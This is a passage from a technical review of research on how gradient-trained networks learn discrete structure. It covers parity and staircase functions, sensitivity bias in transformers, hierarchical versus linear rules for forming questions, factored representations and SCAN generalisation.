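| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A singular value decomposition writes this table as a sum of modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and has a strength s:

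| Pattern across the four items | What it distinguishes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | nothing (what all the items share) | 2.65 |
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | animals from plants | 1.73 |
| (0.71, −0.71, 0, 0) | the bird from the fish | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0.71, −0.71) | the tree from the flower | 1 |

The amount of each mode that the network has learned by time t is

a(t) = s e²ˢᵗ / (e²ˢᵗ − 1 + s/a₀),

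where a₀ is the small amount present at the start and the learning rate sets the unit of time. The curve stays nearly flat, rises steeply and levels off at s, and stronger modes rise earlier. With a₀ = 0.001:

| Time | Shared properties | Animal or plant | Bird or fish | Output for "salmon flies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
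| 4 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

At time 3, the network separates animals from plants but has barely begun to separate birds from fish, so it partly predicts that the salmon can fly, although no training example pairs the salmon with flying. Saxe and colleagues compare this to young children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. A network with a single weight matrix learns all the modes at about the same time and never makes such errors.

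An item's coordinates in the hidden layer are its values in these patterns, each multiplied by √a(t). At time 3, the squared distance from canary to salmon is 0.58, and from canary to oak 1.93. The network has learned a discrete family tree as a set of graded distances. Category membership is also graded, because a typical bird lies further along the bird–fish axis than an unusual one.

Broad distinctions are learned first here because they affect more of the table. Saxe and colleagues proved the same for data in which properties pass down a branching tree with occasional mutations. But the order depends on how strong a category's statistical pattern is, not on its level in the tree, and they also constructed data in which middle-level categories are learned first. A category with too little support in the data isn't learned at all. In one of their noisy data sets, with 1,000 items and 1,600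 features, a group of 40 items that tend to share 40 features is large enough to be learned, but by their formula a group of 30 items and 30 features would not be.

This is a tree of categories, not a syntax tree. Each item has one fixed place in it, so the network never has to bind a word to a role. The result shows that gradient descent can learn a geometric representation of a discrete hierarchy, but not that it would learn one for the structure of a sentence.

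Nonlinear networks can also learn in stages. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) describes how a large network can behave like a smaller one when some of its units are near zero or duplicate each other. Training often plateaus at the best solution for one effective unit, then moves to the best for two, and so on. A unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head. On this account, a solution is simple if it needs few units, whether or not it is smooth. A single head that handles every noun would be simpler than many heads that each handle a few, even though the single head is closer to a rule. The stages depend on the data and the initial weights, and the same network can learn without plateaus if those weights are larger.

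### Why parity gives no hint

Parity is the standard example of a function that is easy to program and hard to learn. If we write bits as +1 and −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product, which is −1 if the set contains an odd number of −1s and +1 otherwise. Parity is hard to learn because the learner doesn't know which bits are in the set.

For three relevant bits, the label is x₁x₂x₃. Suppose the network already uses x₁ and x₂, and both are +1. The label then equals x₃, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so using x₁ and x₂ does not improve the prediction. The same is true of any incomplete subset of the relevant bits.

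Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. With d input bits there are 2ᵈ possible parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. They proved that, whatever the network's current weights, the gradient for a randomly chosen parity differs from the average gradient over all parities by at most

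G² / 2ᵈ

in mean square, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For 30 bits, the denominator is about a billion. So the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is the right one.

The reason is that any function of d bits is a weighted sum of the 2ᵈ parities, and the squares of the weights add up to the function's average square. Anything the network computes can therefore correlate strongly with only a few parities, and at 30 bits its squared correlation with a typical one is about a billionth. Making the network wider or deeper doesn't change this. In their experiments, networks with one hidden layer did no better than chance at around 30 bits, although they had enough neurons to represent every possible answer.

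The theorem rules out learning from gradients that contain small errors, but it doesn't apply to exact gradients on small batches of examples, which contain enough information to identify the parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) constructs initial weights that don't encode the answer but let gradient descent learn parities in a feasible time. These weights set up the network to run a different learning algorithm, so the negative result still holds for ordinary networks with ordinary random weights.

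Parities of a few bits are easier to learn. There are only 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, and standard networks learn the parity of k bits out of n in about nᴼ⁽ᵏ⁾ steps. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which reviews this work, the error stays flat and then drops suddenly, but the weights gradually come to favour the relevant bits long before the drop.

### Staircases and partial credit

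Parity supports Chollet's doubt that gradient descent can find programs, but a small change to the target removes most of the difficulty. Compare x₁x₂x₃ with x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Both depend on the same three bits and contain the same three-way product. The table gives the average label once the network has taken account of some of the bits, when those bits are all +1:

| Bits taken into account | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
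|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1 | 3 |

In the second column, every bit improves the prediction as soon as the network finds it, and finding x₁ makes x₂ easier to detect. Researchers call such functions staircases. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalised the idea with a measure called leap complexity. To compute it, one adds the terms of the function one at a time and counts how many new bits each term introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes it smallest. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as dᴸ⁻¹ for a leap L of 2 or more, and as d for a leap of 1. For 100 input bits, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

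| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |

Adding a two-bit term to the four-bit product cuts the estimated training time from a million steps to a hundred. In one simulation, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a function whose terms introduced one, four, four and five new bits. The network learned the terms in that order, with long plateaus before the larger leaps.

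They proved a version of the conjecture only for two-layer networks, certain functions of normally distributed inputs, and a modified form of gradient descent. The general claim has exceptions for special choices of coefficients. It also assumes that the inputs are independent and symmetric, which may matter more for language. If each bit were instead +1 three-quarters of the time, its average would be 0.5, and the average of x₁x₂x₃ would be 0.25 when x₁ is +1 and −0.25 when x₁ is −1, so a network could reduce its error even on pure parity by using x₁ alone.

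So gradient descent can learn combinatorial functions when their simpler parts are useful by themselves. Language probably has many such parts. Knowing a text's topic helps predict the next word, knowing that the last word was a verb helps more, and knowing the verb's subject helps further. But these theorems don't measure the leaps in real text, so we can't use them to predict which parts of grammar a network would learn easily.

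### Showing the intermediate steps

Another way to give partial credit is to train the network on the steps of the calculation. For the bits 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, one can write down the running products:

1, −1, 1, 1, −1

Each entry in the worked solution is the previous entry times one new bit, and the last entry is the answer. This splits a parity of k bits into k − 1 problems with two inputs each, as in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025). In experiments with such worked solutions, *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) found that the number of examples and the training time grew roughly in proportion to k.

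Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen a similar effect without written steps. Their networks received several pictures, each of a sloping line, and had to output whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When each input contained enough pictures, training only on the final answer made no progress, even after 20,000 training steps. When the researchers also trained the network on the direction of each slope, 2,500 training steps were enough.

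Once a network has learned to solve a problem in written steps, further training can teach it to answer without them. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity from complete worked solutions and then, as the written steps are removed one by one, learn to compute the answer in a single pass. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a related theorem for a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is the number of relevant bits (four layers for 16 bits). Training on the final answers alone would not find either solution in a feasible time, so a network can contain a function that gradient descent could hardly have found without the written steps.

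The network doesn't necessarily carry out the steps in its layers. Tsilivis and colleagues also trained transformers to keep a running total modulo a fixed number, and removed the written totals in stages. Wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones with the same number of weights, though deep networks should have done better if each layer took over one step. As more totals were removed, accuracy fell on sequences from outside the training distribution. The networks seem to have replaced the step-by-step procedure with shortcuts that matched it on familiar data.

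### Functions that one token can change

Transformers have a further bias that comes from their design. The sensitivity of a function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. With 101 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity of all the bits | 101 |
| Whether most of the bits are +1 | about 8 |
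| The first bit | 1 |

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of a long input only with very finely tuned weights. An attention head that takes in all n tokens averages them, so flipping one bit shifts the average by only about 2/n. To reverse the output, the network has to amplify that tiny shift, and it then amplifies small errors in its weights as well. For outputs of ±1, very wide transformers and very long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by an average squared amount of at least

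average sensitivity / n.

This is 1 for parity and approaches 0 for the other two functions. Gradient descent is unlikely to find such an isolated solution, and if it finds one for short inputs, that solution is unlikely to work for longer inputs.

Their experiments fit the theory. For inputs of 4 to 30 bits, trained parity networks became more fragile as the input grew, while networks for less sensitive functions were far less fragile and barely changed. They also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible inputs to random ten-bit functions. On the remaining inputs, the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially with less training data. When the running parity was written out, each step depended on only two bits, and the fragility stayed low even at a length of about 300.

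The theorem describes which solutions are fragile, not the path that training takes. It applies to very long inputs and to transformers that attend in both directions, whereas language models attend only to earlier tokens. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, come closer to describing learning. They derive an upper limit on the error on new inputs for parity problems. This limit grows linearly with the problem's length when the steps are written out, and exponentially when they aren't. But they assume an idealised learner that finds solutions at least as robust as one they constructed by hand, and a large upper limit doesn't prove that the error is large.

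A preference for low sensitivity can also lead to wrong answers. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models on inputs with some bits flipped at random, then tested them on clean inputs. Transformers learned the majority function of a few bits despite the noise, and the median transformer beat the best of 300 LSTMs, an older recurrent design. But transformers usually failed on random functions of a few bits, although their accuracy on noisy inputs was close to the best possible. The best predictor for noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, and the transformers learned something like that predictor.

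A function can have low sensitivity without being smooth. The function that returns the first bit of its input is completely discrete, yet it has almost the lowest sensitivity a useful function can have. Looking up a sentence's subject also depends on only a few words, so a bias toward low sensitivity needn't work against syntax. The bias should matter more for rules in which changing any one of many words can reverse the answer, such as a long chain of negations.

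### Discrete solutions from continuous training

The theories so far explain why some discrete functions are slow to learn. In *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, Wang and Wang (2025) try to explain why continuous training would end in a symbolic solution at all. Their main example is addition modulo n in a two-layer network with so many neurons that one can treat their weights as a continuous distribution.

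They write the weights in terms of waves of different frequencies. The loss then depends only on averages, over all the neurons, of products of three weights: one for each input and one for the output, or two for the same input and one for the output. In one perfect solution, the average is 1 when the weights for both inputs and the output have the same frequency, and 0 for the other products. The network has in effect to set a list of yes-or-no variables. Their central theorem is that, under certain conditions, gradient descent adjusts each average independently of the rest. An average ρ whose target is 1 would then follow a curve like

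ρ(t) = 1 − e⁻ᶜᵗ.

The theorem has three conditions:

- the initial weights follow a normal distribution
- every product contains an odd number of weights, and at least three
- the push that training gives each neuron is rotationally symmetric, meaning that rotating the neuron's weights rotates the push in the same way

Wang and Wang acknowledge that ordinary networks don't meet the symmetry condition, but think that a suitable design could enforce it. There is a more basic problem, because it conflicts with the condition on odd products. Take the product z₁z₂z₃. The push it gives to a neuron's weights is proportional to its slope,

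(z₂z₃, z₁z₃, z₁z₂).

Reversing the signs of all three weights leaves this push unchanged, because each of its entries is a product of two weights. But the symmetry condition requires the push to reverse when all the weights do, so the push must be zero. The same argument works for products of any odd number of weights and for sums of such products.

The conditions can therefore hold at the same time only when the weights have stopped moving. They don't hold at the start of training on modular addition, where the relevant averages are 0 and their targets are 1. The paper also has a variant for a different family of functions with a weaker symmetry condition, and a corrected theorem may be possible, but the main theorem as stated doesn't explain how gradient descent arrives at symbols.

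Even a corrected version would not necessarily favour the symbol view over the manifold view. In this task, a solution built from matching frequencies places numbers on circles and adds their angles. The yes-or-no variables describe which frequencies match, not fillers and roles.

### From a function to a format

These theorems establish how quickly certain networks learn certain functions from certain data. Conclusions about the format of the activations require further assumptions, and the deep linear network shows why. If we multiply the bird–fish coordinate in its hidden layer by 10 and divide the corresponding weights in the next layer by 10, every output stays the same, but the canary is now closer to the oak than to the salmon. Its squared distance from the salmon rises from 2 to 200, while its squared distance from the oak rises only from 2.7 to 52.

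Both networks compute the same function, so no theorem about functions alone can distinguish them. Saxe and colleagues assume that the initial weights are small, which rules out the distorted version and fixes the geometry up to a rotation.

Initial weights also matter in nonlinear networks. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025) gave small networks a two-bit parity problem with continuous inputs. The inputs were two angles, each encoded as a point on a circle. A boundary divided each circle into halves, and the networks had to output whether exactly one of the angles was in the first half.

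A network with two hidden layers first stretched the space near the boundaries and compressed it elsewhere, which turned each angle into something close to a bit. It then combined the bits. A network with one hidden layer learned the same discrete task about equally well, but its internal organisation was different because it mixed the two operations.

Brandon and colleagues then varied the size of the initial weights and left a square region of angle pairs out of the training data. Networks with small initial weights learned to ignore the coordinates that didn't affect the answer, and their representations had few dimensions. Networks with large initial weights kept a nearly random, high-dimensional mixture of all the coordinates. Only the networks with small initial weights gave the right answers for angle pairs in the missing square.

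## What networks learn when the data allow either solution

The most direct way to study an inductive bias is to give a network data that two solutions fit equally well, then check which one it learns. Brandon and colleagues did this on a small scale by leaving a square of angle pairs out of the data. Larger experiments have compared two formats for encoding the same hidden processes and two rules for turning the same statements into questions.

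### Five hidden processes behind one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on tokens that five hidden processes generated together. At each step, every process emits a symbol that the network never sees. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and two have four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination appears in the data as one arbitrary token, with no indication that it stands for five separate symbols.

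To predict the next token as well as possible, the network has to track what the tokens so far imply about the hidden states. A *predictive vector* contains exactly this information, so if two contexts have the same predictive vector, the best predictions for all later tokens are also the same.

A small example has two processes, each with two states, X and Y. In state X, a process always emits 1, then stays in X or moves to Y with equal probability. In state Y, it either emits 0 and moves to X, or emits 1 and stays in Y, again with equal probability. A 0 therefore proves that the process is now in X. If X and Y were equally likely beforehand, a 1 leaves a 1/3 chance of X. The network sees only A for the pair 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11:

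| Token | Chance that process 1 is in X | Chance that process 2 is in X | Chances of XX, XY, YX, YY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0, 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3, 0 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9 |

A factored representation stores the two middle columns, and a joint representation stores the last one. Both contain the same information here, because multiplying the separate chances gives the joint ones. The joint representation has three independent numbers, while the factored one has two. For the five processes in the experiment, the joint representation has 242 and the factored one has 10.

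In this experiment, "tensor product" refers to the joint option, because the joint vector is the tensor product of the separate vectors. In the work on binding, the same operation lets a network reuse fillers and roles, but here it produces one entry for each combination of states. The factored option, like any factored encoding, is combinatorial but not syntactic.

Factoring loses no information as long as the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, one can update each process's state without considering the others. The processes can still influence each other. In a second experiment, each process's behaviour depended on the symbols emitted by earlier processes in a chain, but a factored representation is still exact because the token determines all those symbols.

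#### Room for 242 dimensions, and about 10 in use

The researchers counted how many dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. The predicted count is 135 for the joint representation and 10 for the factored one. In the main experiment, the count started at about 100 and ended at 11. When the processes formed a chain, the count ended at 10.

The networks in these runs had vectors of only 120 entries, too few to hold the joint representation. Networks with 480-entry vectors give better evidence, because they had plenty of room for it and still learned the factored representation. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly at right angles. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the dimensions used for each added up to 14, and all five together occupied 12.

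The factoring was already present in the token vectors before any layer had processed them. These vectors varied in about 12 dimensions, which sorted the 432 tokens by their hidden symbols. Twelve is the number expected if each three-symbol process takes two dimensions and each four-symbol process takes three.

Weight decay can't explain the compactness, because the networks were trained without it. Attention isn't necessary for it, since a small recurrent network also ended with about 10 dimensions. Larger recurrent networks used more, but stayed closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one. The output step may be part of the explanation. All these networks exponentiate scores to turn them into probabilities, so adding one score per process multiplies the processes' probabilities. This is the right calculation when the processes are independent.

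#### When factoring costs accuracy

In a third experiment, noise replaced some of the tokens with random ones, which makes the factored representation inexact. In the two-process example, suppose that a fifth of the tokens are replaced by one drawn at random from all four, and the network sees an A. A genuine A has probability 0.8 × ¼ × ¼ = 0.05, and a random A has probability 0.2 × ¼ = 0.05. So there is an even chance that both processes are in X and an even chance that the token reveals nothing:

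| | XX | XY | YX | YY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chances | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Chances rebuilt from the separate processes | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

Each process on its own has a 0.75 chance of being in X. Multiplying the separate probabilities for each process halves the probability that both are in Y, because the factored version leaves out the fact that the token was informative about both processes or about neither.

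Shai and colleagues tried noise levels from 0.1 to 50 per cent. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, although a joint representation would have allowed better predictions. With little noise, they stayed at about 10. With more noise, they slowly spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved, but even at the highest noise levels the final pattern looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

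This shows that transformers learn the factored representation first. It is weaker evidence that they prefer it at the expense of accuracy. The separate states probably matter more for prediction than the correlations between them, and gradient descent tends to learn large effects before small ones regardless of format. The noise-free runs with 480 dimensions are a better test of preference, because both formats predict equally well in those runs.

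### Two rules for asking a question

Forming questions in English can test whether a network learns a rule that uses sentence structure. A statement becomes a question when an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does", moves to the front. The hierarchical rule uses sentence structure to move the auxiliary of the main clause, while the linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
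|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

Researchers train a network only on questions like those in the top row, then test it on statements like the one in the bottom row. The first word of its answer usually shows which rule it follows. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100 per cent on the test and one that follows the linear rule scores 0, though both are perfect on the kinds of sentences they were trained on. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear few sentences that distinguish the rules, yet all learn the hierarchical one, so people must have an inborn bias towards structure.

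McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran this test on recurrent networks, with 100 copies of each design. They added a second task, changing "my zebra by the yaks swam" to the present tense. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject ("swims"), and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun ("swim"). The table gives the median share of test sentences on which networks followed the hierarchical rule:

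| Network | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Reads words in sequence | 1% | 4% |
| Reads words in sequence, with brackets marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Combines words along a tree that always branches to the right | 5% | 7% |
| Combines words along the correct syntax tree | 99% | 94% |

When the training data did distinguish the rules, both the sequential and the tree-shaped networks could learn either one, so they differed in bias rather than ability.

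Changes unrelated to grammar also affected the results for questions. Adding one type of attention to the sequential network raised its score from 1 to 78 per cent. Copies of another design, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples, scored from 17 to 90 per cent. But no sequential design scored above 5 per cent on the tense task, so McCoy, Frank and Linzen concluded that a general bias towards hierarchy may require building the correct trees into the network.

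Over the next four years, other researchers found that ordinary transformers could learn the hierarchical rule without trees. They attributed this to the length of training, the objective and the data.

#### Training for longer

Early tests also found that transformers learned the linear rule. But Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, noticed that those studies had stopped training once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences levelled off. They trained for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on the test sentences rose to 80 per cent, compared with less than 20 per cent in earlier work, and several runs were nearly perfect. They called this delayed improvement *structural grokking*. Unlike in other cases of grokking, the network starts from another rule rather than from memorised answers.

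Among networks with 2 to 10 layers, those of intermediate depth learned the hierarchical rule most often. To see why, the researchers measured how closely each network's computation resembled one that combines words along a tree. The resemblance was strongest at the depth where networks learned the rule most often. Weight size and attention sparsity didn't predict which networks would learn it, since both grew at every depth.

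All the networks, including those that failed the test, had internal trees close to the correct ones. So a network can compute something much like a syntax tree and still use the linear rule to form questions.

#### Predicting every word

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, found another difference between the earlier studies. The transformers that failed had been trained only to produce the question from the statement. Murty and colleagues trained language models, which learn to predict every word of both. For an example with 21 tokens, language modelling scores all 21 predictions, while the question-only objective scores only the last 10.

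One study compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks. Only language modelling did well on all of them. It averaged about 75 per cent on English questions over five runs, and some runs were perfect. With the standard network size, no run with any other objective was perfect on that task. A recurrent network without built-in trees also learned the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model, so the conclusion that networks need such trees seems to have depended on the objective.

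Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. The linear rule looks simpler if the task is only to choose the first word of a question. But a language model has to account for whole sentences, and a grammar with phrases can describe a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object. A grammar that works strictly from left to right has to describe it again for each position. They scored grammars of both kinds by Bayes's rule:

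P(grammar | data) ∝ P(data | grammar) × P(grammar),

where P(grammar) is higher for shorter grammars. Transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar scored higher. In a case where the left-to-right grammar scored higher, they didn't. This is a correlation, and it concerns how short a grammar is on paper, which may differ from how easily a network can implement it.

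One network can also contain both rules. Ahuja and colleagues searched for subsets of attention heads that followed one rule when they switched off all the other heads. After 15,000 steps, one network scored 30 per cent on the test questions, while one subset of its heads scored 100 per cent and another scored 0. They could still find both subsets late in training. The search failed on untrained networks, so the search alone didn't create the rules.

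When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a subset that followed the linear rule. A network's test score may therefore reflect the balance between two mechanisms rather than the presence of only one. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that removing certain attention heads can raise or lower accuracy on unfamiliar inputs while barely changing it on familiar ones. Accuracy on familiar data therefore does little to constrain that balance.

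#### Clauses in the middle of sentences

In half of the training examples in these experiments, the network must repeat a statement instead of turning it into a question. These examples were meant to expose it to sentences like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found in *Sometimes I am a Tree* that they largely determine which rule a transformer learns for questions.

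Whether a transformer learns the hierarchical rule depends on centre embedding, in which a clause separates a subject from its verb. The researchers trained 50 copies of a transformer on each version of the data, with the same questions in every version but different statements to repeat. None of the copies learned the hierarchical rule when no repeated statements were centre-embedded, but most strongly favoured it when all of them were.

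This fits the finding about objectives. A language model has to predict the main verb of "my walrus who the dogs do like does move" as it reads the statement, and making the verb agree with the nearest noun, "dogs", would give the wrong form. A network that receives the whole statement and only has to repeat it can copy the verb. But this difference can't be the full explanation, because 12-layer transformers that were scored only on their output still learned the hierarchical rule in three of five runs.

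It also changes what the experiment measures. The questions fit both rules, but the repeated statements contain evidence that the language has phrases. A network that learns the hierarchical rule is therefore extending structure from one part of its data to another, and may have no general preference for structure. The result is still interesting for the study of children's language learning, because children also hear far more than questions.

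Qin and colleagues then varied the number of different syntax trees among the centre-embedded statements:

| Different trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but the network applies the hierarchical rule only to structures it has seen |
| 5 to 20 | Test accuracy swings up and down during training |
| 50 or more | Stable training and a general hierarchical rule |

Diversity affected whether a network learned a general rule, and the share of centre-embedded sentences affected which rule it learned. When 99 per cent of the repeated statements had no centre embedding, more diversity in the remaining 1 per cent made networks commit to the linear rule rather than the hierarchical one.

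With mixed data, the rule a network learned also depended heavily on chance. Runs whose test accuracy stabilized ended near 0 or 100 per cent, even when they differed only in their random seed. An average of 50 per cent could therefore mean that half the networks follow each rule and none follows a mixture. Qin and colleagues think the same competition causes structural grokking, because networks trained on only one kind of statement learned their rule without a long delay.

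### Giving a network a stack

Another way to favour hierarchy is to change the network's architecture without giving it syntax trees. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, added a stack, a memory that retrieves the most recently stored item first. Stacks suit nested sentences because a network can store an unfinished phrase, process the clause inside it and then return to the phrase.

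An ordinary stack either adds an item or removes one, and gradient descent can't adjust a choice like that gradually. DuSell and Cotterell therefore used stacks that blend the possible results. If the network gives a weight of 0.8 to adding a vector v and 0.2 to removing the top item, the new top is

0.8v + 0.2u,

where u was the second item from the top. A more elaborate version tracks many possible sequences of operations at once, so the network doesn't have to commit to one analysis of a sentence halfway through.

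Transformers with the more elaborate stack generalised best on several tasks. One stack-augmented model got the entire question right, not just its first word, in 32 per cent of test cases on average. Most earlier networks scored about 0 on this stricter measure, although the tree-shaped network of McCoy, Frank and Linzen reached 69 per cent when given the correct trees. The stack therefore gives part of the benefit of the trees. The model learned by gradient descent to use this discrete structure through continuous operations, but people built the stack in, so its success doesn't show that ordinary networks would develop one.

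Large language models seem to treat the two kinds of rule differently. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on 18 small grammars based on English, Italian and Japanese. Half of the grammars followed the phrase structure of natural language, and the rest used rules about position, such as inserting a certain word in fourth place. The paper reports that the models use separate mechanisms for the two groups. The models had already trained on huge amounts of human language, so this result doesn't show which kind of rule they would learn from ambiguous data.

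### Why surface patterns come first

In *Syntax vs. Semantics* (August 2026), Zhao and Du proposed a reason why networks learn surface patterns before the links between distant words. They use "syntax" to mean surface patterns, such as the "=" and ";" in code. Their "semantics" includes the link between a variable and its definition, which is closer to what this report calls binding.

Suppose an attention head can attend to a punctuation mark or to the definition of a variable. Softmax, the function that turns its scores into shares of attention, gives the definition a share of

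a = 1 / (1 + eᵍ),

where g is how far the punctuation mark's score exceeds the definition's. The gradient that would raise the definition's score is proportional to a(1 − a). If the scores are equal, this is 0.25. If the punctuation mark leads by 5, it is about 0.0066, nearly 40 times smaller. A head that has settled on punctuation therefore receives little signal to look elsewhere, even when the definition would help.

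Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on programs that assign values to variables and add them. At first, the model attended mainly to punctuation and keywords. Its accuracy rose quickly when its attention shifted to the variables. In larger models, an extra objective designed to strengthen the links between variables improved performance on binding tasks more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning.

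The measurements support the attention mechanism better than the paper's other argument, that surface patterns produce much larger gradients. Early in training, the gradients for variables were small, but about the same size as those for punctuation. An important difference from question formation is that punctuation alone can't give the value of a variable, so the network's errors eventually push it towards the right solution. When a network forms all its training questions correctly with the linear rule, that push can come only from the rest of the data.

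### Separate subnetworks for separate subtasks

A network can also learn to solve a task either as a whole or in parts. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In three of them, one shape was inside another and touching it. A network could solve the task by detecting "inside" and "touching" separately and combining the answers, or by learning a template for the whole pattern.

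To tell the two solutions apart, Lepori and colleagues looked for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" with all other weights set to zero. If the network splits the task, this subnetwork should do badly on images that differ only in whether the shapes touch. Deleting it from the full network should also harm the detection of "inside" more than that of "touching". They call such a split *structural compositionality*.

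They often found this split, both in image networks and in a small version of BERT that judged whether subjects and verbs were singular or plural. The split was sometimes incomplete. In one image task, a network detected touching with a small separate subnetwork but spread the counting of shapes more widely. Because a search through millions of weights can find useful subnetworks by chance, the researchers repeated it on untrained networks. Three of the results for one image network were no better than this control.

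Pretraining on ordinary text made the separation in BERT more reliable, but pretraining the image network on images had no clear benefit. Regularisation doesn't seem necessary, since the image networks were trained without weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

These results count against the idea that gradient descent always produces fractured entangled representations. But "inside" and "touching" are two independent attributes, so separating them in a network's weights is the counterpart of factoring and requires no roles or binding. Separate parts also aren't necessarily reusable. Lepori and colleagues cite earlier work in which subnetworks that solved one portion of a compositional dataset often failed on another.

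## Whether the learned structure extends to new combinations

Reusable fillers and roles should let a network handle combinations absent from its training data. Researchers test this by withholding some combinations during training and presenting them afterwards, much as the question-formation experiments withheld whole sentence types.

This tests format only indirectly, though. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) points out that the test examines only outputs, and that a large model's pretraining text may already contain the supposedly new combinations. Failures are also ambiguous, because a network may encode a sentence correctly and then write the answer in the wrong notation.

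### Learning to jump

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced a set of commands called SCAN, which a network has to translate into actions:

```
jump                                  JUMP
jump left                             LTURN JUMP
turn left twice                       LTURN LTURN
jump opposite left and walk thrice    LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

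Thirteen words yield 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni trained many recurrent networks and withheld different parts of the set. These are the best results for each:

| Commands withheld from training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need 24 to 48 actions (training stopped at 22) | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

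The random split is easier than it looks. A network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands still got about 93 per cent of the rest right. But even with 2 per cent in training, the halves of the test commands on either side of "and" or "after" had nearly always appeared before, about eight times each on average, so the network mostly had to join familiar halves.

The results for "jump" and "turn left" differ because of the outputs the networks practised in training. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the networks often produced it among other actions, but they produced JUMP only in answer to the single word "jump". When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 per cent. A system with a slot for any verb would not have needed these extra examples.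 Even the network that succeeded with "turn left" made strange mistakes. For example, it could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) soon challenged this result, arguing that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) their errors weren't systematic, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

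### A hedgehog as an object

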